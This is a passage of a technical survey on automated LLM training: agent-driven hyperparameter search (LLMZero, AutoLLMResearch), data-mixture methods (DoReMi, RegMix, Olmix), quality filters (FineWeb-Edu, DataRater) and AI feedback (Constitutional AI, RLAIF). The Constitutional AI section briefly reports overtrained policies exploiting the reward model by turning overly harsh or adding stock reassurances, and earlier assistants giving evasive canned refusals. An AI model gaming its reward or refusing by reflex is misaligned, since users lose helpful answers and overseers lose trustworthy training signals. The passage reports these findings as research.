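| 3 | KL loss up 16-fold and answers growing from 1,630 to 2,278 tokens, with no gain in score | KL coefficient raised to 0.005, learning rate halved, temperature 0.7 | 33.2% |
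| 4 | More answers cut off at the length limit (8%, up from 3%) | Limit raised from 6,144 to 7,168 tokens, KL coefficient 0.003 | 32.8% |
| 5 | Very small gradients and a flat score | Learning rate raised to 0.00003, KL coefficient 0.005, 12 answers per prompt instead of 8 | 35.6% |

The proposer's reasoning is clearest in phase 3. The policy was moving away from its starting point and writing longer answers without getting more of them right, so the proposer strengthened the KL penalty and reduced the step size. The reasoning in phase 2 is less convincing, because the proposer diagnosed too little exploration but lowered the temperature, which makes answers less varied. The final run includes only three training steps from phase 4, so that phase's higher length limit mattered mostly for what followed. With 500 validation questions, each individual gain is about as large as the sampling error,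 so the overall rise from 29.2% to 35.6% is better evidence than any single gain.

Every method scored zero on nine of the 19 chemistry subtasks, six on improving a molecule and three on reactions. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the base model, which they believe cannot write valid molecules in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. That may not be the full explanation, since the trained model reached 59% on replacing one part of a molecule with another, which presumably also requires valid notation. Better settings cannot help when every answer scores zero, because there is no training signal.

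### How much LLMZero gained

| Task | Before this training | Random search | Free-roaming agent | LLMZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 16.9% | 39.4% | 37.0% | 40.5% |
| Biomedical questions | 31.6% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 42.6% |
| Music theory | 51.4% | 74.4% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| General science | 53.6% | 55.8% | 56.6% | 58.5% |

The chemistry row leaves out the six molecule-improvement subtasks. Averaged over all 19, LLMZero scored 28.5%.

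LLMZero also beat grid search on every task, by a relative margin of 6% to 15%. On the biomedical questions, for example, the score rose from 39.0% to 42.6%, a gain of 3.6 points, or 9% in relative terms. The grid was narrow, with eight trials that varied only the learning rate and the size of the adapter (the small set of added weights being trained).

Random search, also with eight trials, is the stronger baseline on chemistry. LLMZero beat it by 1.1 points but used 10,013 GPU-hours, compared with 4,543 for random search. When Fang and colleagues counted only LLMZero's first eight phases, it scored 37.4%, below random search. A score near 50% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so LLMZero's leads on biomedical questions and music theory are much more reliable than those on chemistry and general science.

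The general science task also shows that validation scores can mislead. Of the eight grid runs, the one with the highest validation score, 65.0%, had the lowest test score, 53.0%, which is below the model's score before training. Five of the other seven scored at least 56.8% on the test. LLMZero had a milder version of this problem. Between its second and third phases, the validation score rose slightly while the test score fell from 59.3% to 56.3%, and the run it finally selected reached only 58.5%. A search of 700 trials needs a separate test set even more than a search of eight does.

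The free-roaming agent was Claude Opus 4.6 working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It planned its own experiments and could resume from any checkpoint. Because it carried its whole history into every decision, its language-model calls cost $3,545 over the four tasks, against $48 for LLMZero. But LLMZero used about 28,200 GPU-hours in total and the agent about 2,500, so LLMZero is more expensive overall if a GPU-hour costs more than 14 cents. The figures for Olmo 3 imply a price of about $2. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match GPU time. The agent scored 2 to 4 points lower with about a tenth of the computing, which may make it better value.

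Other experiments tested which parts of LLMZero matter. When it could not change settings between phases, its score on music theory fell from 82.2% to 72.8%. In a smaller experiment, hiding every measurement except the reward cut the score from 61.5% to 49.5%. With a weaker language model as proposer, LLMZero did worse than ordinary training without search. The proposer's reading of the training curves therefore contributes to LLMZero's performance.

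Some tasks may not need their own search. Fang and colleagues took the schedule that LLMZero had found for music theory and applied it unchanged to the other three tasks. It scored 41.3% on chemistry, slightly better than the dedicated search, and 58.3% on general science, almost the same. It fell well short only on biomedical questions, at 36.2%. A pattern shared by the four best runs may explain these results. The length limit and the number of answers per prompt only increased, while the learning rate and temperature went both down and up. Developers could try that pattern by hand before running a search.

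### Learning from cheap experiments

LLMZero needs many phases of training for each new task, which is impractical when a single run takes weeks. In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to use the results of experiments that need little compute to choose settings for those that need much more. The agent has to infer the trend from the results, whereas μP applies a formula.

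Training such an agent on live experiments would cost far too much, so Guo and colleagues built a lookup table from experiments that had taken more than a million GPU-hours. The agent proposes a configuration and gets the recorded result within seconds. The table covers four types of task:

- the architecture of a language model, where better predictions compete with lower computing cost
- the learning rate and batch size for pre-training
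- the settings for reinforcement learning
- the shares of different sources in the training data

The experiments are classed as small, medium or large according to features such as model size and the amount of data. During training, the agent receives the best configurations from small experiments and proposes settings for a medium one. In the final test, it receives results from medium experiments and gets between one and five attempts at a large one. The large experiments use models of up to 7 billion parameters or up to 20 billion training tokens.

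The agent itself is a small model, with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. It first learns by supervised fine-tuning on attempts that reached the best configuration. Where all 20 attempts at a problem failed, a language model received the answer and wrote an ending that led to it. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward based on all T attempts:

reward = −(T × best − sum of scores) ÷ (T × best − T × worst)

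If the possible scores run from 60 to 80 and three attempts score 70, 76 and 79, the reward is −(240 − 225) ÷ (240 − 180) = −0.25. Repeated or invalid proposals earn −1. Every attempt counts, so the agent cannot rely on one lucky guess.

Guo and colleagues used regret for the final comparison. Regret is the gap between the best attempt's score and the best possible score, divided by the full range of scores. In the example, it is (80 − 79) ÷ 20 = 0.05. The 4-billion-parameter model's average regret was 0.247 before training, 0.144 after fine-tuning alone, 0.190 after reinforcement learning alone and 0.035 after both. The trained agent also beat random search, older methods that learn from past experiments, and much larger commercial models that had no such training.

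However, regret can make small differences look large. In one pre-training example, the untrained agent picked the highest learning rate available, 0.0055, and the trained agent picked 0.00195, for an improvement of 0.67%. The trained agent's reasoning was also shaky. It had seen that the best rate was 0.00195 for a model with 268 million parameters and 0.00069 for one with 429 million, and concluded that the best rate for a model with 536 million should fall between the two, although the trend points to a rate below both. It then raised the rate for the longer run, whereas the cube-root rule in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* would lower it. In an architecture example, the agent had learned to avoid extremes, and it chose the middle of three widths. The choices were good, but a simple rule might have led to some of them too.

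Guo and colleagues also tried training only on experiments whose best settings were the worst ones in the final test. The agent's results got worse, then recovered when the team added more representative experiments. Guo and colleagues estimate that the method would cut GPU costs 3.6-fold over 30 tasks, extrapolating from a few tasks and assuming that the cost of each new task stays the same.

### What developers report about their own systems

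AI companies use such agents on their own training code, but outsiders can rarely check the results. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has language models write variants of a program, scores each variant automatically and uses the best ones as the starting point for more. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one matrix-multiplication routine used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. If both figures are right, the routine took up roughly 5% of the training time, so no improvement to it could have saved more than that.

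Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports results from a test that Anthropic runs on each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

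The test measures how well a model can rewrite, run and time code towards a goal that someone else has set. The starting code stays the same, so the test is a reasonable way to compare models. But the size of the speed-up depends on how slow that code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The task also leaves out the choice of data and objective, and faster code does not make the trained model better. Mythos Preview is much newer than the system behind AlphaEvolve's result, which explains some of the difference between 52x and 1%. Much of the rest is probably because Google's engineers had already spent years making Gemini's training code fast.

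## Learning which data to train on: DoReMi and learned quality filters

Tuning agents such as autoresearch work with a fixed set of training data. Choosing that data means deciding how much text to take from each source and which pages to keep. For years developers made both decisions mainly by judgement. OpenAI, for example, gave Wikipedia extra weight in GPT-3's training data because its researchers thought Wikipedia was high quality.

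In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used a small language model to choose how much of the training data should come from each source, or domain. They worked mainly with the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text from 22 domains. Its creators had set each domain's share by rule of thumb.

### How DoReMi sets the shares

DoReMi first trains a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default shares. The loss of this model on a text gives a rough idea of how well a model of that size can learn to predict it. DoReMi then trains a second model of the same size, the proxy model, and compares the two:

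excess loss = proxy model's loss − reference model's loss

The algorithm takes this difference for each token, counts negative values as zero and averages over the domain. Random strings of characters have almost no excess loss, because neither model can predict them. Very simple text soon has almost none either, because both models predict it well. The excess loss is large where the reference model has learned something the proxy has not yet.

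The objective is a minimax problem, in which two sets of numbers pull in opposite directions:

minimise over the proxy's parameters, maximise over the shares: sum of (share × excess loss) over all domains

For a fixed proxy, the sum is largest when the domain with the highest excess loss has all the weight. Training the proxy on this objective therefore reduces its worst excess loss, and no domain can be neglected for long. In practice the algorithm alternates small steps. It updates the proxy's parameters, with each domain's loss multiplied by its share, and it updates the shares by a multiplicative rule:

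new share = old share × exp(step size × excess loss) ÷ sum of these products over all domains

Here is one update for three domains with equal shares and a step size of 1, the value that Xie and colleagues used:

| Domain | Old share | Excess loss | Old share × exp(excess loss) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.3 | 0.450 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.29 |

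If the excess losses never changed, domain A would have 84% of the weight after ten updates. Normally the extra weight helps the proxy learn domain A faster, which lowers the excess loss there. The algorithm also mixes in a tiny equal weight for every domain, so none drops to zero. At the end it averages the weights over all steps and discards the proxy. The large model then trains on data sampled in those proportions.

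### What DoReMi gained

Xie and colleagues used the shares to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on five language tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than when the same model was trained on the default shares. It matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% of the compute of the full run, so reaching that accuracy took less than half as much compute in total.

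DoReMi raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut that of scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. Perplexity improved on all 22 domains, even those that lost most of their share. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, and that what it learns from other text helps it predict these kinds too.

The default shares were easy to beat because nobody had optimised them. On a second dataset, with eight domains, one round of DoReMi did about as well as equal shares. A second round, which used the first round's shares for its reference model, did as well as shares that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. This is a stronger result than the 6.5-point gain because DoReMi had not used those tasks.

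A larger proxy, with 1 billion parameters, worked worse than the small one. DoReMi gave most of the extra weight to a different web collection, and the final model's average loss on the Pile was 1.54, compared with 1.40 for the small proxy and 1.64 for the default shares. Xie and colleagues suspect that their optimiser works less well on larger proxies. The shares DoReMi found were therefore good, but unlikely to be the best.

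### Fitting a formula to many small runs

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replaced the single long proxy run with many short ones. They trained 512 models, each with only 1 million parameters, on random mixtures of 17 Pile domains. A formula fitted to the results can score a million untried mixtures in under 10 seconds, and they trained the large model on the average of the best 100. The 512 runs together took about 2% of the compute needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model. The Olmo team later also used many short proxy runs for Olmo 3.

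To test the predictions, the RegMix team trained 64 models, each with 1 billion parameters, on other mixtures. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 means the same order. RegMix also matched or beat DoReMi with a tenth of the compute. Like DoReMi, it favoured web pages. Low loss on web text was a more reliable sign of good benchmark results than low loss on Wikipedia.

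Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, tested the details of this approach for Olmo 3. They found that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of domains. Their rule is three runs per domain plus three, or 75 runs for 24 domains. When sources changed during development, they kept the old proportions among the unchanged sources and recalculated only the rest. For example, if web text and code were mixed 3 to 1 and a new source gets 20%, web text gets 60% and code gets 20%. Over five such changes, this method kept 95% of the benefit of recalculating the whole mix each time and needed 74% fewer runs.

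### Whether small models pick the right data for large ones

RegMix assumes that if one data mixture beats another in small runs, it will also win in large ones, which Liu and colleagues call rank invariance. Chen and colleagues found that models with 1 million parameters are too small for this assumption to hold. The mixture rankings from these models had a correlation of only 0.73 with those from 1-billion-parameter models, while the correlation exceeded 0.89 for proxy models with 15 million parameters or more.

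The two teams measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. RegMix predicted the loss on one web domain, and Chen and colleagues averaged over 52 tasks. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) found that even 70-million-parameter proxies ranked mixtures well by loss on one web domain, but did much worse on averages over many domains.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt rank invariance. *AutoScale* (2024) notes that some sources stop being useful sooner than others. Suppose the best small run uses 1 billion tokens each from sources A and B, and the best larger run uses 8 billion from A and 16 billion from B. If the loss follows a power law in each source, the best run at the next step uses 64 billion from A and 256 billion from B. The best share for A then falls from 50% to 33% to 20%, so a developer who copied the shares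 from the smallest run would use far too much of A.

Recent experiments have found such shifts. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), some domains reversed their order of importance when the amount of data grew tenfold. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that larger models do best with a larger share of knowledge-rich text and smaller shares of mathematics and code.

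Other studies support using small models to choose mixtures. *MixMin* (2025) found that mixtures chosen on small models lowered the loss of larger models in every case and raised their accuracy in most. *MergeMix* (2026) found that a mixture chosen on an 8-billion-parameter model beat a hand-tuned one on a 16-billion-parameter model, although this is only a doubling in size. These results are compatible with the best mixture shifting as models grow, because a small model's mixture can stop being the best and still beat a default or hand-made one. Most of the positive studies test only whether it beats such a mixture, not whether it is still the best.

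Developers can reduce the risk by including scale in the formula. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fitted formulas to small runs and used them to predict the best mixture for larger models. Models trained on two of the predicted mixtures scored 56 and 58 on CORE, a collection of language tasks, compared with 53 for training on equal shares.

The learning rate can upset the ranking too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained small models on two versions of the same web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The looser version won at one learning rate and lost at a slightly higher one. A formula for a single training step shows how this can happen:

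change in validation loss ≈ −(learning rate × alignment) + ½ × learning rate² × curvature

Alignment measures how well a step on the training data reduces the validation loss, and curvature measures how much a large step overshoots. Suppose dataset 1 has alignment 1.0 and curvature 40, and dataset 2 has alignment 0.8 and curvature 10. At a learning rate of 0.001, dataset 1 lowers the loss by 0.00098 and dataset 2 by 0.0008. At 0.02, dataset 2 lowers it more, by 0.014 compared with 0.012 for dataset 1.

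Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies with a very low learning rate, 0.00001 or less instead of the usual 0.0003. The proxies learn little, but the comparison becomes more reliable. Across 23 datasets, the correlation between the proxies' ranking and the ranking from a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model rose above 0.95. The method still depends on the validation text, because alignment favours data that resembles it.

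How well small training runs predict the better dataset also depends on the test. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets and found that runs using little compute could predict the better dataset for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and ARC, a set of school science questions. Prediction was difficult at every size for SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations.

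### A classifier that grades web pages

Shares determine how much web text to use, but not which pages. Developers usually choose the pages with a learned quality filter. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, built a well-known one, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). They started from FineWeb, which is 15 trillion tokens of cleaned text from Common Crawl.

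Penedo and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, grade 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. Their instructions listed five criteria, each worth a point, and focused on school-level teaching so that highly technical pages would not dominate. Running such a large model on every page would have taken far too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to predict the grades. It used an existing model to turn each page into a list of numbers, and a linear formula to turn the list into a score. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours. The pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

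Penedo and colleagues compared the datasets by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens of each. With FineWeb-Edu, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the model's lead over chance grew from 8 points to 12. Both benchmarks resemble school exams, and the filter selects for material close to that. Penedo and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 as a compromise, because a higher one would have lowered scores on other benchmarks.

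The classifier had an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of selected pages that Llama graded 3 or higher with the share of all pages graded 3 or higher that the classifier selected. If the two shares were equal, Llama would have graded nearly one in five selected pages below 3. The test treats Llama's grades as correct, so it can't detect mistakes in them.

### DataRater: learning the value of a text from training

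A filter like FineWeb-Edu's still depends on a person's idea of good text. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) instead learns which texts help training. A small model, the rater, scores each text in a batch. The exponential formula that DARTS uses for its candidate operations turns these scores into weights. A language model then takes two training steps in which texts with higher weights count more.

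The algorithm then measures the language model's loss on held-out text. It works backwards through both steps to calculate how a small change in each score would have changed that loss, and adjusts the rater accordingly. After many rounds, developers can use the rater to filter out the lowest-scoring texts.

The best proportion to discard was 75% for the Pile, 50% for a lightly cleaned web collection called C4/noclean, and 10% for C4, its more heavily cleaned version. Filtering improved 73 of 84 results across models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters. In the best case, it saved 46.6% of the compute for a 1-billion-parameter model, after accounting for the compute used to run the filter. On C4, the average gain was small and some benchmarks got worse.

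Training the rater took 58% of the compute needed to train one such model. Even in the best case, the method saves compute overall only if the rater is used for at least two models of that size, or for a larger one if the savings persist at that scale.

### What the filters remove

Penedo and colleagues checked how FineWeb-Edu had changed the range of text. It contained more about education, history and politics and less about business, entertainment and travel. They also measured the perplexity of models trained on each dataset, where lower is better:

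| Test text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in White-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The filter made the model better at predicting formal writing and worse at predicting informal writing. Perplexity nearly doubled on the White-aligned tweets and rose 2.3-fold on those in African American English, which the model was already much worse at predicting. Much of the decline therefore comes from removing casual text in general, but it affects speakers of this dialect more. These results come from one small model and measure how well it predicts text, not whether an assistant would understand the speaker.

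DataRater also favors some kinds of text over others, although nobody specified which. It gave low ratings to scanning errors and tables of numbers, but also to English in capital letters and text in other languages. Calian and colleagues trained it to speed up learning on the dataset it was filtering. The Pile is over 97% English, so text in other languages does little for that goal, even if it would be useful to a multilingual model.

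*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) warns that quality filters always imply a judgement about what is worth keeping, and treats their benefit as an open question. The RefinedWeb team built another web dataset without quality filtering and used more compute to remove duplicates. FineWeb-Edu later beat RefinedWeb on the benchmarks that Penedo and colleagues used, so leaving out the filter also has a drawback, at least on exam-style tests.

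A less drastic response is to filter more loosely. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a version of FineWeb-Edu with a threshold of 2, which keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, four times as many as the stricter version. Developers can also grade several qualities at once. According to *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), Meta-rater scores professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. The Romanian project also predicts several properties of each page, because educational value alone was not enough.

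Adding criteria does not necessarily protect dialects, since a classifier may also mark down casual speech as unprofessional. Developers can check for this by measuring perplexity on dialect text before and after filtering, as Penedo and colleagues did. Outsiders often cannot repeat the check because, as *AboutMe* (2024) points out, some developers describe their filters too vaguely for anyone to reproduce them.

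## Preference labels from a model: Constitutional AI and RLAIF

A language model graded the web pages for FineWeb-Edu. A language model can also judge which answers are better, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the stages of RLHF but takes some or all of the preference labels from a model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) was the first attempt at RLAIF.

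Anthropic researchers wanted an assistant that refuses harmful requests and explains why. Their earlier assistant, trained on human labels, often gave canned refusals because the labellers had rewarded evasiveness. Correcting this with human labels would have meant collecting a new set. Human labels are also harder to inspect than a page of principles, because nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and work out what behaviour they reward overall.

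### Revising answers under written principles

The constitution in Constitutional AI is a list of instructions in plain English. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harm for each phase, along with a few worked examples, and describe the selection as ad hoc.

The first phase starts with a model that RLHF has already made helpful. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour. A program then prompts it to point out what is harmful in its answer, and then to rewrite the answer. For example, when a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app. In its critique, the model wrote that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and in its revision it advised against the idea. The program repeats the cycle four times, with a randomly chosen principle each time.

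The team had 182,831 such prompts, of which people had written 42,496 and a model had written the rest. Four revisions of each answer gave about 731,000 examples. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on these examples, along with about 271,000 answers to ordinary requests to keep it helpful.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones removed less. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they revised without writing a critique first. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more visible, but if a model revises about as well without a critique, the critique is weak evidence of why the revision came out as it did.

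### Comparing answers under written principles

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model, usually a base model, receives a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, one principle and both answers. For example, the principle may be to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities this model assigns to the two options become the preference label.

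The procedure produced 182,831 labels for harmlessness. The team kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, 43% of the total. It trained one reward model on both kinds of label and then ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF. Besides judging helpfulness, people wrote the principles, the worked examples and about a quarter of the harmful prompts, and they carried out the final evaluation.

Fractional labels such as 0.7 worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues also let the judge reason in writing before it chose, which made it more accurate in tests. But the judge usually named a winner in its reasoning, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave extreme answers. The team got the best results by limiting these labels to the range from 0.4 to 0.6, which keeps the judge's choice but discards nearly all of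 its confidence.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness results

Crowdworkers evaluated the models by talking to two at a time and choosing the answer they preferred at each turn. The team used 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness to calculate Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A model with a 100-point lead over another should have its answers preferred about 64% of the time.

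Fine-tuning on revisions alone produced a model that was less harmful than the helpful-only RLHF model but more harmful than one trained by RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also less helpful than either. Models trained by reinforcement learning with AI labels were less harmful than those trained on human labels at any given level of helpfulness, and they were almost never evasive. Having the judge write out its reasoning made the trained model slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful.

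The comparison favours the AI labels in one respect. Bai and colleagues told the evaluators to prefer an answer that engages with the question over an evasive one when both are equally harmless. The human harmlessness labels were collected earlier, without this rule, and probably rewarded evasiveness, so the model trained on them lost partly because it had learned an older standard. The result supports the claim that written principles are easier to change than a stock of labels, but it does not show that a model judges harm better than people who receive the same instructions.

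Too much training also made the policies worse. Some became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most of their answers to harmful prompts, a sign that these policies had begun to exploit the reward model.

### Reading a label from token probabilities

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google tested whether AI labels can replace human ones when everything else stays the same. They used the PaLM 2 family of models and describe their labelling procedure in detail.

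The judge receives instructions, a text and two numbered answers, and the prompt ends with words such as "Preferred Summary=". The next token should be 1 or 2. The program does not need the judge to write anything, because it can read the probability of each token directly:

label for answer 1 = P("1") ÷ (P("1") + P("2"))

If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.42 and "2" a probability of 0.18, with the rest spread over other tokens, the label for answer 1 is 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.18) = 0.7.

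The result depends partly on which answer comes first. The program therefore queries the judge again with the answers swapped and averages the two results for each answer. If an answer gets 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, its label is 0.6. A judge that ignored the content and always gave the first answer 0.9 would give each answer 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, for an average of 0.5. Averaging would remove this judge's bias, but the label wouldn't show which answer is better. The swap also doubles the number of queries.

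A label of 0.6 also trains the reward model to keep the two responses' scores close. The loss is lowest when the sigmoid of the difference between the scores equals 0.6, which happens at a gap of about 0.41, and a larger gap increases it. With a label of 1, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew.

Lee and colleagues measured how often three sizes of judge agreed with human labels on summaries, and how often each judge chose the same position in both orders, which means that it contradicted itself:

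| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Same position chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S (small) | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 62.7% | 56% |

The large judge's position bias nearly always favoured the first answer, while the two smaller judges' bias favoured the second. A fixed correction for first-answer bias would have made the smaller judges worse, which is a good reason to judge each pair in both orders and average the results.

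Lee and colleagues measured the 78% only on pairs where the human rater was confident, so the judge had an easier task than the human raters, who agreed with one another on 73–77% of comparisons in the same dataset. On dialogue, where they applied no such filter, the best prompts reached 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

More elaborate prompts did not reliably help. With short instructions, written reasoning raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. With detailed instructions, adding eight worked examples lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 sampled lines of reasoning also lowered agreement. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) describes another way to prompt a weaker judge. A 13-billion-parameter model first writes its own answer, then uses it as a reference for criticising the others,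 under a principle as general as "best for humanity".

Any agreement rate also depends on how the question is asked. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared separate ratings of each answer with direct choices between answers. The two disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI raters.

### Human and AI labels compared

Lee and colleagues used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each, they took an existing set of answer pairs with human labels, had PaLM 2 L label the pairs again, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. They then trained PaLM 2 XS with each reward model, using the same reinforcement learning method both times, a version of the REINFORCE rule that Zoph and Le used for architecture search. The baseline was PaLM 2 XS after supervised fine-tuning only.

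People then ranked the answers without knowing the AI judge's opinion of them. Three raters assessed each of about 2,000 sets. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, about 160 characters instead of 132, and raters often prefer length. Lee and colleagues therefore also estimated what the win rates would be for answers of equal length:

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
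|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. On summaries, length accounts for more than half of the lead over the baseline, and does so equally for both methods. On another dataset, neither method produced a meaningful improvement after the length correction, so the three reported tasks are ones where preference training works.

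For harmless dialogue, raters judged each answer separately because many pairs were equally safe. They rated 64% of the baseline's answers harmless, 76% of the RLHF policy's and 88% of the RLAIF policy's. The RLAIF policy's lead was significant and remained after the length correction. However, an assistant that declined every request would score close to 100%. Bai and colleagues therefore plotted harmlessness against helpfulness, but Lee and colleagues report only the harmless rate for this task.

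The reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels (74% against 79% on summaries, and 68% against 76% on helpful dialogue), but the final policies were about equally good. A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it, which has to be tested directly. In a small manual inspection, the RLHF policy sometimes invented details, such as an age that was not in the post, and the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind test on 70 examples found no significant difference in quality.

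### The cost of a label

Lee and colleagues estimated the price of one AI label at $0.06, using what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 in 2023. The judge reads about 830 tokens at $0.03 per thousand and writes 61 tokens of reasoning at $0.06 per thousand, and it does so twice because of the swap:

2 × (830 × $0.00003 + 61 × $0.00006) = $0.057

The human price is based on Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 for every 50 words. A post with two summaries has about 304 words, so each comparison costs about $0.67. At these prices, labelling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $5,500 with a model and $62,000 with people.

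The ratio of 11 to 1 is a rough guide. The prices are from 2023, and the experiment used PaLM 2, not GPT-4. The estimate also leaves out the cost of training human raters, the higher pay of experts, and the cost of writing and testing the judge's prompt. It doesn't account for speed, which may matter more to developers. When the instructions change, a model can relabel the whole dataset without anyone hiring or retraining a workforce.

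### A judge no larger than the policy

In the main experiment, the judge was much larger than the policy, so some of its ability may have passed to the smaller model. Lee and colleagues repeated the summary task with PaLM 2 XS as the judge. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the large judge, and the difference was not significant. At equal summary length, they preferred each policy to the baseline 59% of the time.

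This is surprising because the small judge agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs and contradicted itself on more than half. The result may be partly due to random errors cancelling out over tens of thousands of pairs. The reward model trained on the small judge's labels reached 66.4% accuracy, slightly more than the judge achieved on easier pairs.

Another variant, direct RLAIF, leaves out the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the judge reads each new answer and gives it a score from 1 to 10. The program again uses the token probabilities:

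score = 1 × P("1") + 2 × P("2") + … + 10 × P("10")

If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. The program rescales it to lie between −1 and 1. Using the judge's score directly as the reward avoids the problem of the policy drifting away from the reward model's training examples, but the judge has to run throughout training.

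With the small judge, direct RLAIF beat the baseline on 74% of summaries, or 65% at equal length. Raters also preferred it to the version with a reward model 60% of the time. On helpful dialogue, it beat the baseline 66% of the time. There the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, so the policy improved without scores from a stronger model.

### How much a strong judge explains

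Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, questioned the gains that developers of open models had reported from RLAIF. These developers typically fine-tuned their models on answers by GPT-3.5 and then used preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues asked whether the preference stage would still add anything if GPT-4, which was already available, also wrote the answers.

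They took about 46,000 prompts from a public collection and several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. For RLAIF, they fine-tuned a model on 10% of the prompts and used the rest for preference training with DPO. Each preference pair had one answer from the teacher and one from the fine-tuned model. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference stage. The evaluator compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

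| Answers for fine-tuning | Preference labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | none | the starting point |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | often more than 10 points better |
| GPT-4 | none | as good as the previous row or better, for every base model |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | little or no better than GPT-4's answers alone |

The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues conclude that almost all of the gains came from using a judge stronger than the teacher.

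They also suggest a mechanism. Preference training reweights the answers that the policy already gives:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

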